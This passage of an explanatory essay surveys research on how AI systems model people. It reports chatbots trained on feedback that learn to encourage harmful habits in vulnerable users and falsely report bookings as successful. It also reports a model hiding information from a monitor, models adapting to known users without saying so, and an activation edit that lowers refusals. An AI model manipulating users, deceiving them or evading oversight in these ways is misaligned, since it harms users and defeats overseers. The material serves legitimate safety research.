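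Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested this kind of comparison on 2,892 pairs of headlines from the news site Upworthy. Both headlines in each pair were for the same article. The site had shown them to readers at random, and one had clearly drawn more clicks. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the results of earlier tests, picked the winner 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent without that training. Claude Opus 5.5, asked directly, was right 72.1 percent of the time. Even a model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2 percent after training on the clicks, better than any of the chatbots.

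The trained predictors are explicit human models, since the researchers built them to predict clicks and a planner could query them about any headline. They are also small enough for almost anyone to run. A useful simulator therefore already exists for headlines. It still relies on thousands of past tests on real people for its training data, but those tests can serve any number of later searches. It is less reliable when the choice is harder. Given all the headlines tested on an article, about four on average, the 8-billion-parameter predictor picked the most clicked one 46 percent of the time.

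Outside headlines, the benefit of training depended on what Jung and An were predicting. It was large for likes on short videos. On 200 new videos, given the titles and information from the video frames, their trained model was right 78 percent of the time and an ordinary chatbot 58 percent. When they predicted how long people would watch short videos, the trained model was right only about 56 percent of the time, not far above chance. A simulator would add most at a very large service by tailoring messages to individuals, but the trained model did no better than an ordinary chatbot at predicting which news article a particular reader would click. With the reader's history available, it was right 38.1 percent of the time on a fresh sample of 3,000 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, without special training, 38.6 percent. Both did much better than chance, which was about 22 percent in the main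 dataset.

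## The case that the task and the incentives matter more than the form

The planner build and the ratings build do the same job, which requires predicting students, and both are rewarded based on how students respond. A third view holds that these shared features explain most of the danger. A system that designs transistors has little use for knowledge of people in any form, but one that sells subscriptions needs a lot of it and can profit from misusing it, whether the knowledge is stored in a component or in the weights.

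### What the system has to do

In the 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah suggested rating AI systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model people. Shah's main claim was that a system's rating depends primarily on what its designers ask it to do, not on where its training feedback comes from. One example was iterated amplification, a proposed training method in which a system learns from how people break hard problems into easier ones. Shah thought this method could produce a very capable physics system that knows little about people, even though people guide its training.

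Garrabrant pointed out that the people in such a scheme also oversee the system's reasoning, and Shah conceded that this matters. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, since a predicted measurement is right or wrong whoever checks it, but feedback on reasoning depends on what the overseers find sensible, so the system also learns about them. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning would give a physics system ten times as much information about people, a number Shah admitted making up, but would give a sales system only about 1 percent more.

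Most of the claim holds even with this concession. Suppose that, with feedback on results alone, the physics system has 1 unit of information about people and the sales system has 1,000. If feedback on reasoning raises these to 10 and 1,010, the task still makes about a hundredfold difference.

However, Shah's claim is about how much a system models people, not what form the model takes. An assistant for students will model people extensively whether its knowledge of them is in a separate component or spread throughout the system, and its designers still have to choose between the two. Showing that this choice is secondary also requires an argument about when a system uses its knowledge against people.

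### When changing a mind raises the score

A system built to maximize a score will tend to manipulate people if changing their minds raises the score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and each later one scores +100. By the third, the gains outweigh the loss, so a recommender that maximizes Bob's total score will convert him. Converting him earns the same total whether a planner calculates it from an explicit model of Bob or a system learns the strategy by trial and error.

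Training on user feedback can quickly teach a chatbot to single out users who reward harmful behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for it. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

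The chatbot targeted vulnerable users because this earned the most positive feedback. Suppose 98 of 100 users reward honest advice and 2 reward encouragement. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 98 thumbs up, one that encourages everyone gets 2, and one that tells the groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets 100. The chatbot in the experiment had no purpose-built component for spotting vulnerable users. Another language model played the users, so the experiment did include a human model that could be queried, but the chatbot could not query it during a conversation.

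Changing a network's instructions also changes its behavior, even with the same weights. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when researchers explicitly pushed the model toward them, and in 8.8 percent when the push was not explicit. *CogManip* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 used emotional control when its instructions prioritized a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option or making the user more dependent. It also reports some manipulation without any such instruction, so an assigned goal isn't the only cause.

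Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, makes a related distinction between what a system has learned about people and what its training rewards. Around 2015, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards because it hadn't learned that people cared about it. Current chatbots have learned that people care about such things, but Dragan now worries that developers have no reliable way to turn that knowledge into the training target, and instead use a reward learned from people's flawed feedback.

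These findings are good evidence that goals matter but weaker evidence that form doesn't, because none of the experiments gave an explicit and an implicit human model the same goal and compared the results. The incentive may also be milder in practice than in Williams and colleagues' simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users sometimes rate conversations favorably even when the chatbot risks weakening their judgment, for instance by settling a question of values for them. But a standard preference model, which scores replies during training, favored such replies only sometimes, and less strongly than user ratings would suggest.

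### Explicit models as safeguards

If incentives cause the trouble, designers should try to remove them. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective, the scoring rule that held Ana's fear fixed, does this with a causal diagram. A small version for Ana has two chains of arrows:

message → what Ana understands → exam points

message → Ana's fear → exam points

The planner can have an incentive to control Ana's fear only if a chain of arrows runs from the message through her fear to the reward. The method deletes the arrow from the message to her fear and scores each message in the edited diagram. The other chain stays, so the planner still gains by explaining things well.

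Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with a robot fetching ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push that person into the river. An ordinary planner pushes the person in and earns 10. A planner with the path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so the short way is worth nothing and the planner takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot does take the short way, so it still responds to what happens to people but has no incentive to push them in.

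Carroll and colleagues' 2022 recommender, trained with a penalty for shifting people's preferences, takes a softer approach. It judges each recommendation by three sets of preferences:

score = value(current) + a × value(initial) + b × value(natural),

where "natural" means the preferences the user would have developed by seeing random content, and a and b set the strength of the penalty. A recommender that turns users into fans of whatever is easiest to supply does well on the first term and badly on the other two. With all three terms weighted equally, value by current preferences fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while value by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The users lost some engagement, but what they saw suited the people they had been at the start.

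Like the path-specific objective, this penalty requires a named variable for what it protects, and the ratings build has no such variable. An explicit human model is therefore part of the safeguard in both methods.

A less demanding version predicts several kinds of user behavior instead of a single reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) argues that this lets designers see which behavior a system is exploiting and then reward or penalize that behavior separately. If the ratings build predicted both the star rating and whether students return to the exercise, its predictions might distinguish flattery from good advice.

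Explicit models can also correct the feedback itself. In an early experiment, raters watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes believed it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. They approved, so training rewarded the wrong movement. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model what the rater believes and credit the approval to that. They describe behavior as a list of features, each with a strength, and write

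feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature),

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature × value of feature).

If designers know the believed strengths, they can use the feedback to work out the values and then apply those values to what actually happened.

This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. Suppose a rater scores tutoring sessions and always believes that a calm student has also understood the chapter. If the rater gives a session 5, we learn that calm and understanding are worth 5 together, but not how much each is worth. If the rater also gives 1 to a session in which the student seems calm but confused, we can infer that calm is worth 1 and understanding 4. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this condition. They accept that nobody can specify a rater's beliefs exactly, and suggest building a broader model that "covers" the true one, meaning that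 it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. The work is theoretical, so we don't yet know how well the method corrects real feedback.

### When the human model is wrong

All these safeguards give the wrong protection when their model of the human is wrong. If a rater saw the hand miss and approved of a good attempt, but Lang and Forré's method assumes the rater was fooled, the method wrongly attributes the approval to a successful grasp.

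The 2022 recommender study shows how large such errors can be. Because its users were simulated, the researchers could check their learned user model against the users' true preferences. For a recommender trained against the learned model without a penalty, the model estimated a total value of 7.17 across the three sets of preferences, but the true value was 3.36. For the penalized recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true value 15.52. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but gave the manipulative one more than twice its true value. The overestimate was smaller for an unpenalized recommender trained directly on the simulated users, 8.91 against 6.33, which suggests that the first recommender had partly learned to exploit the user model's mistakes.

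Designers can catch some errors by checking a model's predictions. When Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave their method a wrong account of how preferences lead to choices, it predicted choices less well, which designers could treat as a warning. But this check only detects mistakes that show up in what people choose. If Ana hides her fear and studies anyway, a model that misses the fear may still predict her behavior well.

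Conversations with simulated users can even develop in the opposite direction from those with real users. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared how both groups interacted with chatbots. With real people, the user's flattery and the chatbot's increased each other. Simulated users flattered far more from early on, and the chatbot flattered less when they became more flattering. Designers who tested for runaway flattery with these simulated users could see it fade in testing and then grow in actual use.

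A more accurate model of a person would give better protection but also be more useful for manipulation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favors learning what individuals want, though it acknowledges that a system that did this could work out which arguments and emotional appeals would overcome a particular person's resistance.

### Whether designers can remove the incentives

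If designers could reliably remove the incentive to manipulate without using any model of the person, form would matter much less. The best attempt, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2025), changes how training assigns credit. Suppose the ratings build tells Ana on Monday that her friends give bad study advice, so she relies on the build more and gives it five stars on Friday. Ordinary training credits Monday's message with Friday's stars. MONA credits each message only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing the outcome. Training then rewards isolating Ana only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

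In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, where a monitor missed it. It did not learn to do this under MONA, a training method that used the same feedback.

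MONA's protection has two large gaps. It doesn't remove the incentive to sway a rater within a single step, so it can't stop the ratings build from learning that one flattering reply earns five stars. It also fails if the overseer's judgment depends on outcomes, including simulated ones. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker would do next, the hidden signals came back. A company that scored its tutor by how a simulated Ana would later behave could see a similar problem.

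Some current research uses simulated people as a source of reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to report how well an assistant is serving them, and uses those reports as a reward over whole conversations. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) rewards simulated engagement and acknowledges that others could use such rewards to make systems addictive. In both designs, an explicit model of people supplies the incentive that the safeguards are meant to remove.

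Making a system more short-sighted isn't a general solution either. A recommender that looks one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, because showing the first video loses 100 points, but it does have an incentive to show clickbait, because users lose trust only later. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change, and found that each either permitted unwanted influence or was too cautious to be useful.

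They describe both 2022 methods as attempts to judge a system by the preferences people would have had without it, and give an example where this fails. Derek dreams of being a poet but would never pursue it on his own, and would hate the life if he did. Without the system he would go on dreaming, so pushing him into poetry scores well by those preferences, even though it makes him miserable. The safeguard can fail here even with a perfect model of Derek, because it judges the outcome by the preferences he would have if he had never tried the life.

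Removing an incentive to influence people also doesn't remove all influence on them. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences, but even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw. Their method is safe only where unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm.

Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing method is enough without unrealistic assumptions. They had a second language model discard harmful conversations before training. In a ticket-booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

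The incentive argument is right that neither form is safe when the system is rewarded for manipulation, but form still matters. The methods that target a particular kind of influence need a human model that designers can identify. MONA doesn't need one, but it also doesn't prevent flattery within a single reply. To protect Ana from that flattery in the ratings build, designers would need to know what the network has inferred about her and whether it is using those inferences.

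## Whether an implicit model of a person can be found and read

The case against implicit human models assumes that nobody can reliably locate one inside a network. In 2024 many researchers would have agreed. Jin and colleagues tested for hidden inferences by rewording questions because they thought interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, could not find such an inference and change it directly.

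The same year, another team trained probes on the activations of an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters to estimate each user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The team also built a dashboard that showed these estimates next to the chat. People who tried it said it helped them understand the chatbot's answers and notice biased ones. But the probes covered only four traits, and by themselves they could not show which estimates the chatbot relied on.

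### Copying a belief from one network to another

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a short list of numbers that holds what a language model has inferred about its user and that researchers can read and rewrite. Ana's message about chapter 4 shows how the method works.

The researchers first add a multiple-choice question about Ana's emotional state after her message and record the probability that the network gives each option. Language models can give an option a higher probability because of its position, so the researchers ask each question in at least four versions, rotate the options and average the results. They call these averaged probabilities the network's "belief". This belief can be wrong about Ana, and the researchers can obtain it without asking her anything.

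Next they make two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, and freeze the weights of both. The teacher gets only Ana's message and the student gets only the question, so on its own the student lacks the information needed to answer.

Two small matrices connect the copies. The read map, A, compresses about 4,000 of the teacher's activations into a user vector of 128 numbers. The write map, B, expands that vector and adds it to the student's activations at the same layer:

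v = A × (teacher's activations)

student's new activations = student's activations + B × v

Anything the student's answer reflects about Ana must have passed through those 128 numbers. Training then adjusts A and B, and nothing else, until the student's answers match the belief recorded at the start. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

loss = Σ b(x) × ln( b(x) / s(x) ),

where b(x) is the recorded probability of option x, s(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the options. Suppose the recorded belief is 80 percent "stressed" and 20 percent "calm". A student that answers 50–50 has a loss of 0.19, one that answers 70–30 has a loss of 0.03, and an exact match has a loss of zero.

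After training, the researchers can extract a user vector from any conversation without asking questions. They read the vector by training probes on its 128 numbers. They can also change how the network represents a user. For example, they take the average vector for users it represents as stressed, subtract the average for users it represents as calm, and add the difference to the network's activations through B.

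### How well reading and writing work

Holmov and colleagues tested the method on three networks with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 58,000 conversations, of which roughly 27,000 were ordinary chats and 31,000 were prompts written to get around safety training. The 13 attributes included gender, income, emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial.

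The probes did almost as well on the short vector as on the full activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 0.67 on the vector and 0.70 on the activations, compared with 0.32 on random numbers. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common answers equally. The gap between the vector and the activations was at most 0.04 on each of the three networks. These scores measure agreement with the network's own answers, so they don't show how often the network was right about people.

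To test editing, the researchers counted how often a change made through the user vector flipped the network's answer about a user. They compared this rate with the rates for ordinary steering on the raw activations and for random vectors.

| Network | User vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

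The result for Llama is by far the strongest. On Qwen, even random vectors flipped more than a quarter of the answers, so part of the effect there comes simply from disturbing the network. The learned write map also helped. Replacing it with a random one made the edits work less well for 85 of the 86 belief changes on Llama, and for most of them on the other two networks.

Holmov and colleagues also measured refusals, because flipping answers to a quiz doesn't show that a network uses a belief in its ordinary work. Llama refused 98 percent of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers shifted its belief about the user's intent from adversarial toward benign, it refused 62 percent of the same requests. Random vectors of the same size and an edit to its belief about the user's gender each lowered refusals only to 87 percent, so the belief about intent does affect what the network does.

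This is good evidence against the premise that engineers can't point to an implicit user model. They can find a small network's representation of a user trait and change the network's behavior by editing it, provided they choose the trait in advance and can access the network's activations. It is less clear that this would work as well in the much larger networks behind commercial chatbots, since the study covers three networks of similar size and edits each at a single layer.

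A probe built for one network may partly work on another. Holmov and colleagues rotated and rescaled user vectors from one network to fit a second, using only conversations in which the two networks made different inferences about the user. A probe built for the second network then recovered the first network's inference 53 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent after a random rotation.

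Locating a user model also makes it easier to misuse. Anyone who can edit the network's belief about the user's intent can make the network less cautious, as the refusal experiment showed. Holmov and colleagues point out that such edits require access to the network's activations, and that people with this access already have stronger attacks, such as retraining the network. Still, a located user model has lost some of the protection of being hard to find, and a planner could use it somewhat like a designed component.

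### Why editing one belief changes others

In the planner build, an engineer who changes Ana's stress from "high" to "low" leaves her mastery of chapter 4 at 0.3. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute also flipped the network's inference about each of the other 12 an average of 37 percent of the time, or four or five attributes per edit.

This figure is a rough measure of entanglement within a user model, and it probably overstates the problem. Traits are correlated in real people, so learning that a student went to university may be a good reason to revise a guess about the student's income. The researchers also chose the editing strength that flipped the most target beliefs while making no more than 15 percent of the answers unusable, and a gentler edit might have fewer side effects. But the figure covers only beliefs about the user. It doesn't measure damage to the network's knowledge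 of fractions or exam dates, which experiments on removing human modeling test more directly.

Four of the edits pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical directions). They made a user seem more benign, more trusting of AI, more tolerant of its errors and more friendly in conversation. An engineer who wanted the assistant to treat Ana as more trusting would probably also make it treat her as more harmless, and so make it less likely to refuse her requests. An auditor who saw a change along this direction couldn't easily tell which of the four beliefs about the user had changed.

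### Probes that pass their test and then miss real users

The easiest way to train a probe for a user's traits is to use examples that state them. A researcher can put "I don't have much money" before an unrelated question and be certain of the correct label. Holmov and colleagues built 15,000 such examples and trained probes on Llama's activations. The probes scored 0.99 on new examples with stated traits, but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the network had to infer the traits. Guessing would score about 0.34. Scores for the other two networks fell similarly, from 0.98 to about 0.4.

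Probes trained on natural conversations generalized better, scoring 0.70 on natural data and 0.72 on stated traits. The comparison somewhat favors them, because the correct labels in the natural test are the network's own multiple-choice answers, and these probes were trained on answers of the same kind. But an auditor cares about natural conversations, and the first set of probes did little better than guessing on them.

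Probes for other kinds of hidden information can fail in a similar way. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), language models read sequences generated by artificial random processes with hidden states. A probe trained on one version of a process could recover the model's estimate of the hidden state for similar versions, but did poorly on dissimilar ones.

This could falsely reassure an auditor about the ratings build. Ana never writes that she is stressed, so a probe trained on sentences like "I'm stressed" might find nothing, and the auditor might conclude that the network doesn't represent her stress.

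How much an auditor learns when a probe finds nothing depends on the probe's actual sensitivity. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50 percent chance that the network tracks unstated panic, and the probe never raises a false alarm. If the probe would detect this tracking 95 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If it would detect it only 20 percent of the time, the chance is still about 44 percent. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, likewise thinks interpretability can demonstrate that an AI is misaligned, but that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

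An accurate reading can still mislead an auditor who doesn't know the network's defaults. Holmov and colleagues found that user vectors cluster tightly around an average, which amounts to a default user. In all three networks, this default user is a benign, emotionally neutral, middle-income European man without political leanings, although the networks were highly confident only about "benign". A reading of "emotionally neutral" for Ana might mean that the network has inferred she is calm, or that it has inferred nothing yet.

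Readings also go out of date. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports an experiment in which a different user took over partway through a conversation without any announcement. The network's internal estimate of the user's age group usually adjusted within one or two turns, and it adjusted fastest for adolescents. An auditor who checks only Ana's first message would miss whatever the network infers from her later ones.

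### Reading without a fixed list of traits

Belief Self-Distillation can find only what researchers think to ask about. If the ratings build has learned which students will accept flattery in place of help, a probe for income or age won't show it. Other methods try to read activations without requiring researchers to choose in advance what to look for.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders that turn a network's activations into descriptions of what it has inferred about its user. They worried, for example, that a chatbot might infer that its user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. Their decoder revealed more than asking the chatbot directly, worked in new contexts, and predicted how the chatbot would behave after targeted edits to its internal computation. Asking in words is the simplest way to query the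 ratings build, but these results suggest it can miss information in a network's activations. According to Holmov and colleagues, the decoder approach, known as LatentQA, requires training a separate decoder for each network.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) dropped the questions as well. They trained one copy of a network to describe its activations in ordinary text, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. The descriptions mentioned traits of the user that the network could infer, such as gender or occupation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions also revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

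Training in this method rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool that lists the concepts active partway through a network's computation. They report that it picks up intermediate steps in the network's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors.

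### Adapting to people without saying so

Many current chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might be able to find the user model there. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *User awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude 280 user identities through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can include a user's email address in the model's input. The identities belonged to four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented colleagues of those people, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. In one, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to follow through.

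Claude's confidence that it would follow through was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. The effect was larger for some individuals, including Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. With her, confidence was 5 points lower, and Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Zhong and colleagues doubt that any company trained these differences in on purpose. If they are right, the differences are an example of an implicit model of people that nobody had noticed.

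Claude almost never mentioned the user's identity in its written reasoning. A second AI system, which could read only summaries of that reasoning, found a mention in 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84 percent. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 networks from several companies. Confidence was lower for Askell on 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant on 16. Older networks often mentioned the user in their reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64 percent of cases. The latest GPT and Claude networks did so in less than 3 percent of cases, though Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63 percent.

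These shifts are small, and Zhong and colleagues don't consider them obviously harmful in the situations they tested. But they show that two common kinds of audit, testing with invented names and reading the model's written reasoning, can miss behavior that depends on real people. The second can miss it even when the names are real.

Written reasoning may become even less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic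 Vision for Interpretability*.

Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers poorly understand their limits, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. For now, auditors can make useful discoveries about a large implicit user model, but they can't open a complete record as they can with the planner build.

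### What a belief shows about intentions

Suppose the auditor's tools work and show that the ratings build represents Ana as stressed. As Garrabrant argued, helping people and manipulating them draw on the same knowledge, so the auditor learns what the network has inferred about Ana but not how it will use that inference.

Researchers have traced the path from a model's belief about a user to its behavior in simple cases. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. Inside the network, signs of harmful intent and a pattern linked to refusal together reduced the weight given to the correct option. When the researchers suppressed the refusal pattern, accuracy rose to 93 percent.

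Goel and colleagues describe this work as preliminary, and their task was easier than an audit would be. They knew which behavior they were looking for and could tell from a single letter whether it had occurred. Flattery in a long conversation has no such marker, and some of it may be good teaching.

An auditor could still run a similar experiment on the ratings build by keeping Ana's message fixed, raising the network's belief that she is stressed, and comparing the replies. If the assistant stops correcting her mistakes and starts praising her, the belief is probably causing the praise, though the auditor would have to rule out the other beliefs the edit changed.

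The experiment wouldn't show what the praise is for. Unlike the planner build, the ratings build may contain no separate goal that the auditor can look up. The auditor would then have to judge the praise by its effects, such as whether students who receive it do worse on Friday's exam than similar students whose mistakes the assistant corrected.

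## Whether human modeling can be cut out after training

If auditors can't tell how the ratings build will use its model of Ana, the company might try to remove that model. It would train the network as usual, then find the parts that model people and switch them off. If this worked, an implicit human model would be removable, like the user-state component in the planner build, and the case against implicit models would be much weaker.

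### The hope of 2021

In 2021, Dai and colleagues reported that BERT, an early language model, stored simple facts in a handful of neurons, the units that make up a neural network. By changing the activations of a few neurons, they could make BERT more or less likely to name Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan, even when they reworded the question. When they erased the neurons for a whole type of fact, such as people's places of birth, its accuracy on those facts fell by about half.

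Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought the technique might one day ensure that a system isn't modeling humans, if it could be scaled up to remove all the relevant knowledge. Hubinger was thinking of "microscope AI", a system that people study for what it has learned instead of letting it act.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, was more skeptical. Removing the neurons for a single fact, about 6 out of 40,000, cut the probability of the right answer by only about 40 percent (from 0.5 to 0.3, for example), so much of the information about the fact remained in the network. Christiano also doubted that these neurons did nothing else. Removing about 0.02 percent of BERT's neurons lowered the probability of other right answers by 0.4 percent, a larger side effect than he expected in a network trained with a tenth of its neurons switched off at random. Even when removing neurons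 spoils an answer, this doesn't show that they stored the knowledge, because the network may need them only to retrieve it.

Hubinger found much of this reasonable, but thought locating even the first 40 percent of a fact would be progress. Another commenter objected that designers would need an exhaustive list of what the system must not know. Listing everything a network might learn about which students accept flattery, and when, is much harder than listing a fact like the capital of Azerbaijan.

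### A map of four abilities

Five years later, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for whole abilities instead of single facts. The researchers studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a distinct network in the human brain, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models develop a similar division without being designed to.

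Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. In one social task, Ali goes to either the gym or the library every day, and the network has to output what Ali wants (to exercise or to study). The nine social tasks also cover emotions, beliefs, relationships and moral judgments.

The most direct way to find the neurons behind a task would be to change them one at a time and see whether the answer changes. But these networks have between 1.3 million and 2.5 million neurons of the kind the researchers examined. A technique called attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

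attribution = (activation on original question − activation on altered question) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron would shift the network's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for the gym and 0.5 for the library, and its gradient is 0.1. Its score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. Another neuron may respond just as strongly to the change of place, but if its gradient is zero it has no influence on the answer and scores zero. The score is an approximation, because it assumes that a large change in a neuron has proportionally the same effect as a small one.

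Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task and measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number in either set. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 top neurons, two tasks in the same domain share about 460 of them and two tasks in different domains share about 120. Two random sets of that size would share about 2, so different domains rely on largely different neurons but still overlap far more than chance would predict.

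The researchers then checked these estimates by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the network worked on a different task, replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the altered version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
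|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), which has the most tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. Social reasoning shows the smallest drop of the four domains. It is also the only domain where the difference between the two kinds of drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), although its tasks shared significantly more neurons with each other than with tasks from other domains.

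Even 7.9 points probably overstates what an engineer could remove this way, because activations from the altered question take information away and also push the network toward the wrong answer. The usual ways to remove information are to set the neurons to zero or to their average values. When Han and colleagues tried both on one network, Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on social tasks fell by 1.5 points with zeros and 1.9 points with averages, compared with 6.2 and 8.0 points for formal reasoning.

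### Why social reasoning is hard to ablate

One possible explanation is redundancy, meaning that the network can reach the same conclusion in more than one way. Suppose one group of neurons in the ratings build infers panic from Ana's exam date, and another infers it from her three rereadings of chapter 4. If each group detects panic 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, the network detects it 99 percent of the time, because it misses only when both groups fail. Ablating either group lowers that to 90 percent. An engineer who tested the groups one at a time would see two small effects and might conclude that neither group matters much, although ablating both would remove the ability.

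Social reasoning may also be several abilities. Han and colleagues measured whether the neurons behind one task matter for another, and the overlap among social tasks, 8.6 percent, was the lowest within any domain. Working out what someone believes from what they saw may have little in common with judging whether it is appropriate to open a sibling's package. If so, engineers would face the problem the commenter raised in 2021, because they would have to list the abilities and find each one.

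The search may also have missed some of the relevant parts. It covered neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and only at the last token before the answer. It didn't cover attention, which carries information between tokens. A network would presumably need attention to connect what happened in a story with who was there to see it.

Ablating more neurons weakens the targeted ability further, but it also does more damage to other abilities. When the researchers ablated the top 5 percent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1 percent, the average drop within the targeted domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the drop in other domains rose from 2.0 to 16.6 points.

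### What goes missing along with theory of mind

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether networks use the same internal mechanisms to reason about minds and to understand implied meaning, such as irony, hints and indirect requests. An assistant often needs to understand implied meaning. For example, if Ana writes "Great, only six more chapters", it should recognize the irony and not congratulate her.

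The researchers borrowed their method from brain imaging. They gave 20 language models stories that require theory of mind and similar stories that don't. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to predict where Tom will look. Its control story is about a printed bus schedule that no longer agrees with the real departure times, so it involves outdated information but not anyone's beliefs. The researchers picked out the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, up to 1 percent of the total, and set them to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units that showed the least difference.

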